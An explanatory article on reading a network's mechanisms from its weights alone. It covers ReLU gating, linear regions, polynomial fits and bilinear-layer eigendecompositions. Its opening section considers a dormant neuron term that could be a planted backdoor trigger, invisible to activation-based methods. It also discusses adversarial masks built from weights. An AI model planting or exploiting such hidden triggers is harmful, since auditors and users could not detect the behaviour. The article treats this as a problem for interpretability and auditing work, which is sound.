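# Can a neural network's mechanisms be read from its weights without reference to data?

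## What does it mean to read a mechanism from weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the function does well on a set of examples, and after that they stay fixed. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, defines it in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as reverse engineering networks from the learned weights down to algorithms that people can understand. Most work in the field nonetheless involves running a network on example inputs and recording what happens inside it. A smaller body of work is aimed at finding the mechanisms in the weights alone, and researchers disagree about how far that can go.

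### Networks and their weights

The simplest kind of network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases, which also count as weights) and applies a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's output is then h = ReLU(Wx + b). Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, since W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next.

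Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total for each position in the text. Two kinds of layer add to this total. An attention layer computes how relevant the earlier positions are to the current one and adds a blend of information from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, much as the simple network above would. At the end, one more matrix converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

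Each logit is a sum because the stream is a sum. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) splits the logits of a one-layer transformer into a direct path from the current token, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE with a final "E", even though the top-scoring token is "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly high on all three.

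Researchers usually want to describe a network in terms of features rather than raw numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah says the easy definition of a feature is a meaningful property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a car, that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. Olah finds this unsatisfactory because it excludes any feature that humans don't understand. The broadest alternative, that any function of the input is a feature, is too broad because it would include a "car and cat detector".

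Early work found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which causes interference between them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, and reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results concern neurons, but the residual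 stream is a separate bottleneck. The model that Turner and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens have to overlap even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

### What counts as a mechanism

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The first step is already hard. A network's architecture divides it into units such as neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), but the review presents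 evidence that a single unit often does several unrelated jobs and that one job may involve many units.

A mechanism, in the sense that matters for this debate, is a part of the computation that one can describe, and ideally remove, on its own. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the idea a precise form. Write all of a network's weights as one long vector θ. Each mechanism is then a vector in the same space, and the mechanisms add up to the whole:

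θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Their example is a network's stored knowledge that the sky is blue. This knowledge can correspond to a single vector P even though the neurons involved may be spread across several layers. Changing the weights along P changes the output on inputs that require this fact, but ablating P (removing it from the weights) should not change the output on other inputs.

Many different sets of vectors add up to θ, so the sum alone cannot identify the right one. A neuron-by-neuron list also adds up to θ, but Braun and colleagues call such a list perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They therefore also require that each part be simple and that as few parts as possible be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training distribution (the inputs it meets in training and how often each occurs). We can check the sum using only the weights, but we need inputs to count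 how many parts each input requires. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a computation inside a network is.

### A term that never acts on the data

Two inputs and two neurons are enough to show the difficulty:

y = ReLU(x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5)

Suppose that x₂ lies between 0 and 1 in all of the network's data. Then x₂ − 5 lies between −5 and −4, so the ReLU always returns zero. Deleting the second term would not change any output on the data, but at x₂ = 6 that term adds 100.

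The neuron is always at zero when the network runs on its data, but someone reading the weights can find the term directly, along with its threshold of 5 and slope of 100. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a proposal for using language models to interpret the weights of other networks, makes the general point that activation methods cannot detect hidden behaviours unless one knows which inputs to probe.

A reader of the weights cannot tell why the term is there. It could be left over from initialization, since a neuron that outputs zero on every training example gets no training signal and can keep its initial values. It could also be a trigger, put there by someone who trained the network to behave differently when x₂ is large. Both histories can produce exactly the same weights, and a method that takes only the weights as input must return the same answer for both. In a network with billions of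 weights, a deliberate trigger might leave other marks that an accident would not, but that has to be tested by experiment.

The importance of the term is just as unsettled. Ranking the terms by output weight depends on how the network is written. The second term's output weight is 100 times the first's, but 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5) is the same function as ReLU(100x₂ − 500), whose output weight is 1. Average contribution doesn't depend on how the network is written, but it does depend on the distribution of the inputs. If both inputs are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, the averages are as follows.

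| Range of x₁ and x₂ | Average of ReLU(x₁) | Average of 100·ReLU(x₂ − 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 6 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 125 |

The weights are identical in all three rows.

### What "data-free" can mean

Some researchers describe their methods as data-free. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), for instance, applies the label to a framework that analyses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by decomposing its weight matrices. The label can cover three separate claims:

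- The method runs without example inputs.
- Its result holds on every input.
- It needs no distribution to decide which components matter.

A method can run without example inputs and still give no guarantee about its answer. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model sees another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, which the paper calls "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". The language model's answer can still be wrong. A method that uses no example inputs may also rely on other information about the inputs. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, discusses how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, identified from the weights which game a small network had learned to play. Astra needed no example inputs, but it knew what the inputs meant because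 the network's input channels had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects".

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, measured how such answers can fail. He trained 60,000 small image classifiers, each to recognise one class out of 1,000, and then trained a second network to name the class from a classifier's weights. The second network's first guess was right 71.3% of the time. When the classifiers had learned two classes, both appeared among its top ten guesses only 8.1% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled the classifiers' neurons, which should wreck their behaviour but barely change their weight statistics. With one layer shuffled, the second network still did much better than chance, so it was relying partly on something other than behaviour.

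A method can also use no examples and still depend on a distribution throughout. *The Weights Already Know* (Henry, 2026) describes a challenge run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, in which contestants calculate what a network's weights do to a whole distribution of inputs, without sampling inputs or running the network. The averages in the table above are a small case of this. Each can be calculated with a short integral and is true only for its own range.

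Work on individual weights may rely on data both to produce explanations and to check them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation of when each weight should be active, then checks it on held-out data.

A result found by looking at data can still hold on every input. A researcher might run the example network a thousand times, notice that y is never negative, and then prove it from the formula, since neither term can fall below zero. An exact result may also not rank the parts it describes. The formula for y is correct on every input but doesn't show which of its terms matters. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) gives more useful exact descriptions of bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and have no other nonlinearity.

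### Reading a program, or explaining behaviour on data

Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the computer's memory. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one at a time, because the volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Programmers have the same problem with software, and they solve it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. The weights are a finite description too, if people can learn to understand them. One objection is that only realistic inputs matter. Olah answers that realistic inputs still seem to form a very high-dimensional space, because an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

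Others add that data can mislead. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, imagine a model whose two inputs always lie on a complicated curve that the model doesn't use. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher who studies them may mistake it for something the model has learned. Weights, they write, contain the model's entire functional structure "because they are the model". Atkinson worries about the opposite error, in which a method tied to one data distribution misses behaviour that only a rare combination of input properties triggers. The second term of the example network is such a case.

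Two interpretability teams have recently put less emphasis on complete explanation of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks' mechanisms towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

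One objection to reading networks like programs is that how important a part of a network is always depends on the inputs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built this into *Causal scrubbing* (2022), its method for testing explanations of networks. The method defines the behaviour to be explained as the average of some quantity, such as the network's error, over a chosen distribution. Redwood's researchers prefer the average because a full account of the outputs would have to cover noise as well, so even a randomly initialized network, which does "nothing interesting", would need an explanation. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post argues that nobody can say how safe a classifier that separates A from B is without knowing what A and B are, and that the same weights might be safe on one distribution of problems and unsafe on another. Turner and colleagues, who also hope to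 read networks like programs, add that two features that never interact on the data can still have a large weight between them.

Much of this is consistent with Olah's analogy. In Olah's example, the statement y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and a weight likewise makes sense only to someone who understands the activations it connects. Source code also does not show which of its branches ever run. A programmer who finds a branch for x₂ > 5 has to look at the rest of the system to learn whether x₂ ever gets that high, and for a neural network the rest of the system includes whoever supplies the inputs. An engineer who wants a smaller version of the example network for use only on inputs between 0 and 1 can safely delete the second term, but an auditor checking the same network before its public release cannot ignore that term, because strangers will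 choose x₂.

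## Why do nonlinear activation functions hide what weights do?

In a network without nonlinearities, multiplying the weight matrices together shows how each input affects each output. This doesn't work with ReLUs, because the input determines whether a neuron passes its value on or returns zero. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) calls this the main obstacle to understanding models from their weights. It says ReLUs "are not meaningful without inputs" and proposes building networks from bilinear layers instead.

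### One set of weights, many linear maps

A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes y = W₂·ReLU(W₁x). For a particular input x, let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then

y = W₂ D(x) W₁ x

W₁ and W₂ are the same for all inputs, but D(x) changes from one input to another. This switching on and off is an example of gating. Two neurons are enough to show its effect:

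y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

| Input (x₁, x₂) | First neuron | Second neuron | Linear map near this input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | on | on | 2x₁ | 4 |
| (1, 2) | on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 3 |
| (−1, −2) | off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| (−2, −1) | off | off | 0 | 0 |

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 divide the plane into four regions, and the network computes a different linear map in each. (Biases would move the lines and add a constant to each map.) A small increase in x₂ raises the output near (1, 2), lowers it near (−1, −2) and has no effect in the other two regions. Multiplying the two matrices while ignoring the ReLUs gives 2x₁, which wrongly implies that x₂ never affects the output.

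One formula covers all four regions: y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). We can derive it from the weights by algebra alone, so the ReLUs in a network this small can be interpreted without example inputs. Larger networks are harder to interpret this way because they can have far more regions.

### How many regions there are

A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2^N linear regions, since each neuron is either on or off. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows how depth helps a network reach a very large number of regions. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so two neurons can fold the number line at zero and put x and −x in the same place. If a later layer bends its output at 1, the bend appears at both 1 and −1 in the original input. Each further layer can fold the space again and double the copies, or more than double them if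 it has more neurons. The maximum number of regions therefore grows exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width. By the paper's formula, a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons has at least 34,668,544 regions for some choice of weights.

Networks in practice have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions for random weights. With two inputs, they expect about half the square of the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. For three layers of 32, that is 96²/2, or 4,608. They then trained such networks to memorize random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The count rose somewhat but stayed within a small multiple of 4,608. They think this is because a neuron creates many regions only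 if its input crosses the threshold repeatedly, which requires very large or carefully coordinated slopes that gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding.

Montúfar and colleagues pointed out that small changes to the weights do not destroy the regions, so random weights have some chance of producing a very large number of them. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) takes the low counts in practice as a sign that weights producing so many regions fill only a small part of the space of possible weights.

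These counts are low partly because the input has only two dimensions. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With that many inputs, a single layer of 96 neurons normally has all 2^96 possible regions, or about 8 × 10^28. (Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST counts include only regions crossed by particular lines and planes through the input space.) The 60,000 training images can fall in at most 60,000 of those regions, so studying the network only on those images reveals a tiny fraction of its linear maps. There are also too many maps to list from the weights, which is one reason why proofs about ReLU networks take so much computation.

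### Gates in transformers

Many language models use smoother nonlinearities than ReLU, such as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z. GELU multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1, while ReLU multiplies it by either 0 or 1.

Transformers also have two other kinds of gate. In an attention layer, the softmax function turns the relevance scores into the shares of the blend, which are positive and add up to 1. Normalization layers divide each token's vector by a measure of the vector's size or spread. In both cases, the network computes multipliers from the input and then applies them to that same input.

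*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write an entire transformer as one linear operator. For an input X, it records the attention shares, the divisors in the normalization layers and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input. (With ReLU, this ratio is the 0 or 1 in D(x).) Once these multipliers are fixed, every layer is linear, and multiplying through the layers gives an operator T_X that turns X into the transformer's output exactly. The operator contains all of the model's weights, but it is specific to X. It is also very large, because it links every dimension of every input token to every dimension of every output token. For BERT-base, one of the models tested in the paper, a text of 128 tokens gives an operator with about 9.7 billion entries, while the model has about 110 million weights.

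Atad and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the operator T_X when the input changes slightly, from X to X + ε. The bound is the size of T_X times the size of ε, plus the change in the transformer's output. Reusing the old output would give an error equal to the second term alone, so the bound does not guarantee that T_X does any better. An experiment on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, gives some evidence that the operator is useful beyond one input. The researchers chose three examples of a relation, such as the one between a profession and its workplace, averaged their operators, and applied the average to new examples. On most relations, it matched the model's answer more often than an earlier linear method did, although both were close to guessing on some, such as the typical age for an occupation.

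*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) froze the gates in a similar way in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the frozen map reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. Golden could also read some of the map's contents. Llama 3.2 3B continues the text with "most", and the strongest output directions of its frozen map correspond to words such as "most" and "one".

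The linear map of a ReLU network holds throughout a region of inputs, but Golden's maps differ for every sequence and fail even for inputs close to the original. The same failure occurs in a single GELU, which multiplies its input z by a gate that depends on z. At z = 1 the gate is 0.84, so the frozen map is 0.84z, which gives the right output at that point. But if z rises slightly, the gate rises too, and the true output grows at a rate of 1.08 instead of 0.84. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) does recover exact linear regions for a transformer with ReLU-like activations, but only when the input is a single token, so that attention has no other tokens to combine.

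### Replacing the nonlinearity with a polynomial

Another approach is to replace each nonlinearity with a polynomial, whose coefficients are the same for every input. For instance, if a network's output contains the term 3x₁x₂, the 3 describes how strongly x₁ and x₂ interact, whatever their values.

No polynomial stays close to a ReLU for all inputs. Only a constant polynomial stays within a fixed distance of zero for all negative inputs, and the gap between a constant and the ReLU grows without limit as positive inputs increase. Anyone who replaces a ReLU with a polynomial must therefore choose which inputs it should fit well.

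Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use a probability distribution to make this choice. Suppose the input to a single ReLU is normally distributed with mean m and variance 1, and we want the straight line with the smallest average squared error. The slope of this line is always the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For a normal input, this ratio equals the average derivative of the function, by Stein's lemma. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the slope is the probability that the neuron is on, which is Φ(m). The constant term is the height of the standard normal curve at m.

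| Mean input m | Slope Φ(m) | Constant | Share of the output's variance that the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 99% |

All three rows describe the same ReLU. The line fits well when the neuron is nearly always on and badly when it rarely turns on. A neuron that responds to a trigger would rarely turn on, so the line would fit it badly.

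Belrose and Rigg do the same calculation for whole MLP layers, with polynomials of any degree in principle. They assume that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution or a mixture of several. They justify the normal distribution by arguing that it assumes the least beyond a given mean and covariance, so the polynomial cannot pick up finer details of a dataset. The formulas need no example inputs, but they do need means and covariances, which in the MNIST experiments came from the ten classes of digits.

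A quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs of a network with one hidden layer on a mixture of normal distributions that imitates MNIST. A quadratic in 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and products, and solving for all their coefficients at once required too much computation. Belrose and Rigg instead used formulas to calculate the coefficients for standard normal inputs, then adjusted them by training on samples from the mixture.

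Another experiment shows that even the linear fits capture something the network relies on. Belrose and Rigg took the most important input directions of the linear fit and removed them from the test images. Removing four directions lowered the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. The method may not extend to harder cases, since polynomials of degree three or more take too much computation for large layers, and Belrose and Rigg say their approach alone can do little if the quadratic fits poorly.

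Other simplifications also depend on where the inputs lie. The software package *nn2poly* (Morala and Ucar, 2025) builds polynomials from Taylor expansions of the activation functions. A Taylor expansion requires a point rather than a distribution, and a truncated one is generally reliable only near that point. Expanding a ReLU around any positive number gives its input, z, and expanding it around any negative number gives 0, so neither expansion includes the bend at zero. For attention, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that a softmax layer acts linearly on the distribution of tokens if that distribution is normal and the prompt is infinitely long.

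### Do the weights split into independent parts?

Gating also bears on whether mechanisms can be separate parts of the weights, as Braun and colleagues' method assumes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a more recent version of the method, which still requires the parts to add up to the full set of weights.

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum, but the network's output may not split into matching contributions. Suppose that W₁ = A + B in the formula y = W₂D(x)W₁x. While D(x) stays the same, the contributions of A and B to the output add up exactly. But D(x), which determines which neurons are active, depends on A and B together, so removing B can switch neurons on or off and change A's contribution.

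A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a comes from one mechanism and b from another, turns on once a exceeds 1 if b is 0, but once a exceeds 0 if b is 1. Each input shifts the other's threshold. If both are 1 the output is 1, although either alone would give 0, so the output can't be divided into a part from a and a part from b. Neurons in large models have thousands of inputs, and their weights would need to be unusual for the mechanisms behind those inputs to work independently.

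Superposition can cause a similar problem without any ReLU. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and a matrix multiplies everything in the plane by 5. If we split the matrix into three parts that each multiply one feature by 5, the parts add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. Shrinking each part by a third corrects the sum, but then each part alone multiplies its own feature by only about 3.3. A defender of additive parts can answer that the matrix is one mechanism because it treats all three features alike. That seems right, since no change to the matrix could stop it from acting on one feature and leave its effect on the other two intact.

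The best case for additive parts comes from networks designed by hand to compute in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design for computing the logical AND of every pair of yes-or-no inputs. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it turns on only when at least two of its inputs are active. The network reads the AND of two inputs from the many neurons that receive both. A third active input would disturb some of these neurons, but if few inputs are active at once, this is rare and has little effect on the combined reading. In designs of this kind, many circuits can share the same neurons while their weights add up to the weights of the whole network. However, the assumption that keeps the interference small, that few inputs are active at once, is an assumption about the data.

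Trained networks may work differently from the theoretical designs. Braun and colleagues report that additivity approximately holds in all the small networks they studied. In one test, they took a "compressed computation" model, which had learned to perform more computations than it had neurons, and removed random combinations of its inactive parts without much effect on the output. However, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that networks trained on tasks of this kind, and on the pairwise AND task, need not use the designs' mechanism, and that having far more features than neurons is consistent with several mechanisms. The test therefore supports additivity in that model, but it is weak evidence that larger networks compute the way the designs do.

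A mechanism might also be removable even if the weights do not split into a fixed sum. Suppose b in the example above is nearly always 1, so the neuron computes ReLU(a) on typical inputs. Subtracting the weight that carries b leaves ReLU(a − 1). To keep the first mechanism working as before, an engineer would also have to change the bias from −1 to 0, which requires knowing the usual value of b.

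## Which networks can be read exactly from their weights?

A network made only of linear layers is easy to read from its weights but can do very little. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear model correctly classifies only 23% of the digits in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Small nonlinear networks in the same tests reach 84 to 88%.

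Bilinear layers can express more than linear ones because they multiply input features together. Each output is a polynomial in the input features, so reading it from the weights requires no approximation.

### A layer built from products

Each neuron in a bilinear layer has two weight vectors, w and v. It takes the dot product of each with the input and multiplies the two results:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

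The entry of the matrix wvᵀ in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the output depends only on the average of the entries at (i, j) and (j, i). We can therefore replace wvᵀ with its symmetric part, Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), without changing the output for any input.

If w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), both rows of the matrix wvᵀ are (1, −1). Its off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, average to zero, so Q has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The neuron therefore computes x₁² − x₂².

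Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, that it stretches or flips without turning. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues, then

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The output is a weighted sum of squared projections onto the eigenvectors, with no cross terms. In the example, the eigenvectors are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Dropping the second eigenvector leaves x₁², which is wrong by x₂². This error is at most |x|², the squared length of the input. For any bilinear layer, dropping a set of eigenvectors changes the output by at most |x|² times the largest absolute eigenvalue dropped. This bound follows from the weights alone and holds on every input. Bounds exist for ordinary networks too, but they take far more computation.

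A real layer has many neurons, and another matrix combines them into outputs. To study one output, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5, we multiply each neuron's matrix by that neuron's weight in the score and add up the results. The sum is again a single symmetric matrix. We can include biases by adding an input that always equals 1.

Doubling w and halving v changes the weights but not Q, so Q doesn't depend on how the neuron is written, unlike the size of a ReLU's output weight. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices match. But the function doesn't determine the neurons. One neuron can compute x₁² − x₂², as above, but so can two neurons that compute x₁² and −x₂² separately. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025), a review, reports that in a related kind of deep network, with polynomial activation functions,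 the function determines the weights if and only if the function of each pair of successive layers determines that pair's weights.

Eigenvalues depend on the units of the inputs, so they can't reliably rank the eigenvectors without data. If we record x₂ in units ten times smaller, as z = 10x₂, the same function x₁² − x₂² becomes x₁² − 0.01z², and the second eigenvalue shrinks from −1 to −0.01. An eigenvector's average contribution to the output is its eigenvalue times the average of (e·x)² over the data. Ranking by eigenvalue alone matches the ranking by average contribution when the inputs spread equally in all directions, but it can be badly wrong when they don't.

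### Reading a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers with a linear input layer, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. For each digit in MNIST, they computed Q from the weights and drew its eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret but generally detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

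Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across five training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the size of the model (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). An earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), also ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution on the images. The eigenvector with the largest average contribution often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue, so the rankings from weights and from data roughly agree on MNIST.

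Some eigenvectors revealed overfitting. In models trained without added noise, they had large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where MNIST digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images removed these values. A reader can see the large values in the weights, but has to know that the digits sit in the middle of the image to recognise them as a fault.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause errors when added to an image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so a mask in the shape of one eigenvector might activate several. To avoid this, they solved for a pattern with a projection of 1 on the chosen eigenvector and 0 on nine others. They did this without any training and without running the network. A mask built this way for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same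 mask with its pixels shuffled, and it made the network mistake more images for a 3. For a model trained without noise, they made a second kind of mask that used only the outer edge of the image. They limited that mask to pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images, so constructing it required information about the dataset.

The clearest success used a task from a 2023 interpretability challenge, in which contestants had to work out the rule used to label a classifier's training images. The label was "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The researchers who first solved the challenge needed the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. Its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector was a picture of the target.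 Two smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect slight overfitting. The rule suits the method unusually well, because a squared projection is large for both a pattern and its negative. A rule of a different form might be harder to find.

The same property of squares means that one eigenvector can represent two things. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts showed 1s slanting in different directions. Another eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines probably cancels this response, so someone who looked only at the eigenvector that responds to 4s would be misled.

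They expect more mixing when inputs are sparse. If each MNIST digit occupied only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector could hold a separate pattern for each quarter, because no input would contain two of them. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, but a network's features may not be, so a feature can be split across several eigenvectors.

### Where data returned in the language models

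A digit classifier's ten outputs have obvious meanings, but the output of a layer in the middle of a language model has no such labels. Pearce and colleagues first had to find meaningful directions in it, which they did with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained on recorded activations, that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The directions therefore come from data, although the coefficients that connect them come from the model's weights.

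The main example is from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of words such as "good" and "safe". For this output feature, input features for negation have strong positive interactions with those for negative sentiment, while neither kind interacts much with itself. The layer thus computes something close to a logical AND, making a positive word more likely if the text contains both a negation and a negative sentiment.

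The eigenvectors show how a sum of squares can do this. A product of two features a and b can be written as

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If only one feature is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both features equal 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The model's feature has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, and these nearly match the equal and opposite pair in the formula.

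Pearce and colleagues say they chose this circuit because it was a good example. An approximation from its two main eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, rising to 0.76 at large activations. They then tested many features in three models, the largest with 335 million weights. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature, and it exceeded 0.75 for most features with two. All of these figures include only inputs on which the feature is active. Correlations on the remaining inputs were generally lower, which the researchers attribute to noise. Approximating a feature on the inputs that activate it is a weaker result than the exact formula for the whole layer.

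The scores also depend on how long the autoencoder trains. On one layer of the largest model, the researchers trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, even though the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The language model's weights were the same throughout. Whether the layer appears simple depends on which output directions one examines, and here those directions came from data.

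In a smaller test, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg avoided autoencoders by using a one-layer language model, where the output directions correspond directly to words. Most of the eigenvectors they examined for "swim" had a single clear theme, such as sentences about aquatic animals. The top positive one combined two themes, as it was active after "love to", where a verb fits, and in sentences about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit".

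### From one layer to a whole network

The exact formula above covers one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies the first layer's outputs, which already contain products of two inputs, so its own output contains products of four. The polynomial's degree doubles with every layer, reaching 8 after three layers and 2^L after L layers.

Such a stack can be decomposed backwards from the last layer. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found the last layer's eigenvectors, treated each as an output of the layer before, and found that output's eigenvectors in turn. A two-layer model with 300 dimensions can have 300 × 300, or 90,000, first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. In their MNIST model, usually only one positive and one negative eigenvalue stood out in the second layer, so most of the branches could be ignored. The count still grows exponentially with depth, and they don't expect the method to scale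 to large models.

Dooms and colleagues developed a more efficient method for stacks of bilinear layers, which they call χ-nets. Their algorithm first rewrites every layer except the last so that the layer preserves lengths, and moves whatever was removed into the next layer. It then works back from the output, computing how much each direction in each hidden layer contributes to the coefficients of the whole network's polynomial. Directions that contribute little can be deleted.

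The researchers deleted about 70% of the 256 hidden dimensions in a three-layer χ-net with about 85% accuracy on SVHN without any loss of accuracy, and deleting 90% lowered accuracy slightly. Analysing each layer separately would not have shown that so many dimensions could be removed. By one measure of how many dimensions matter, the four connections between layers used 83 to 229 dimensions when the researchers decomposed each layer on its own, but 2 to 13 when they took the rest of the network into account. The first two layers were almost linear, since products with the constant input made up about 90% of their size.

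The algorithm also guarantees that deleting dimensions keeps the error in the network's coefficients, relative to their total size, within a limit the user chooses. This also bounds the error in the output on any input, but in a three-layer network the bound grows with the eighth power of the input's length (counting the constant input), so doubling that length makes the bound 256 times looser. Dooms and colleagues have not yet derived a bound on the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes). They list bringing the dataset into the decomposition as ongoing work.

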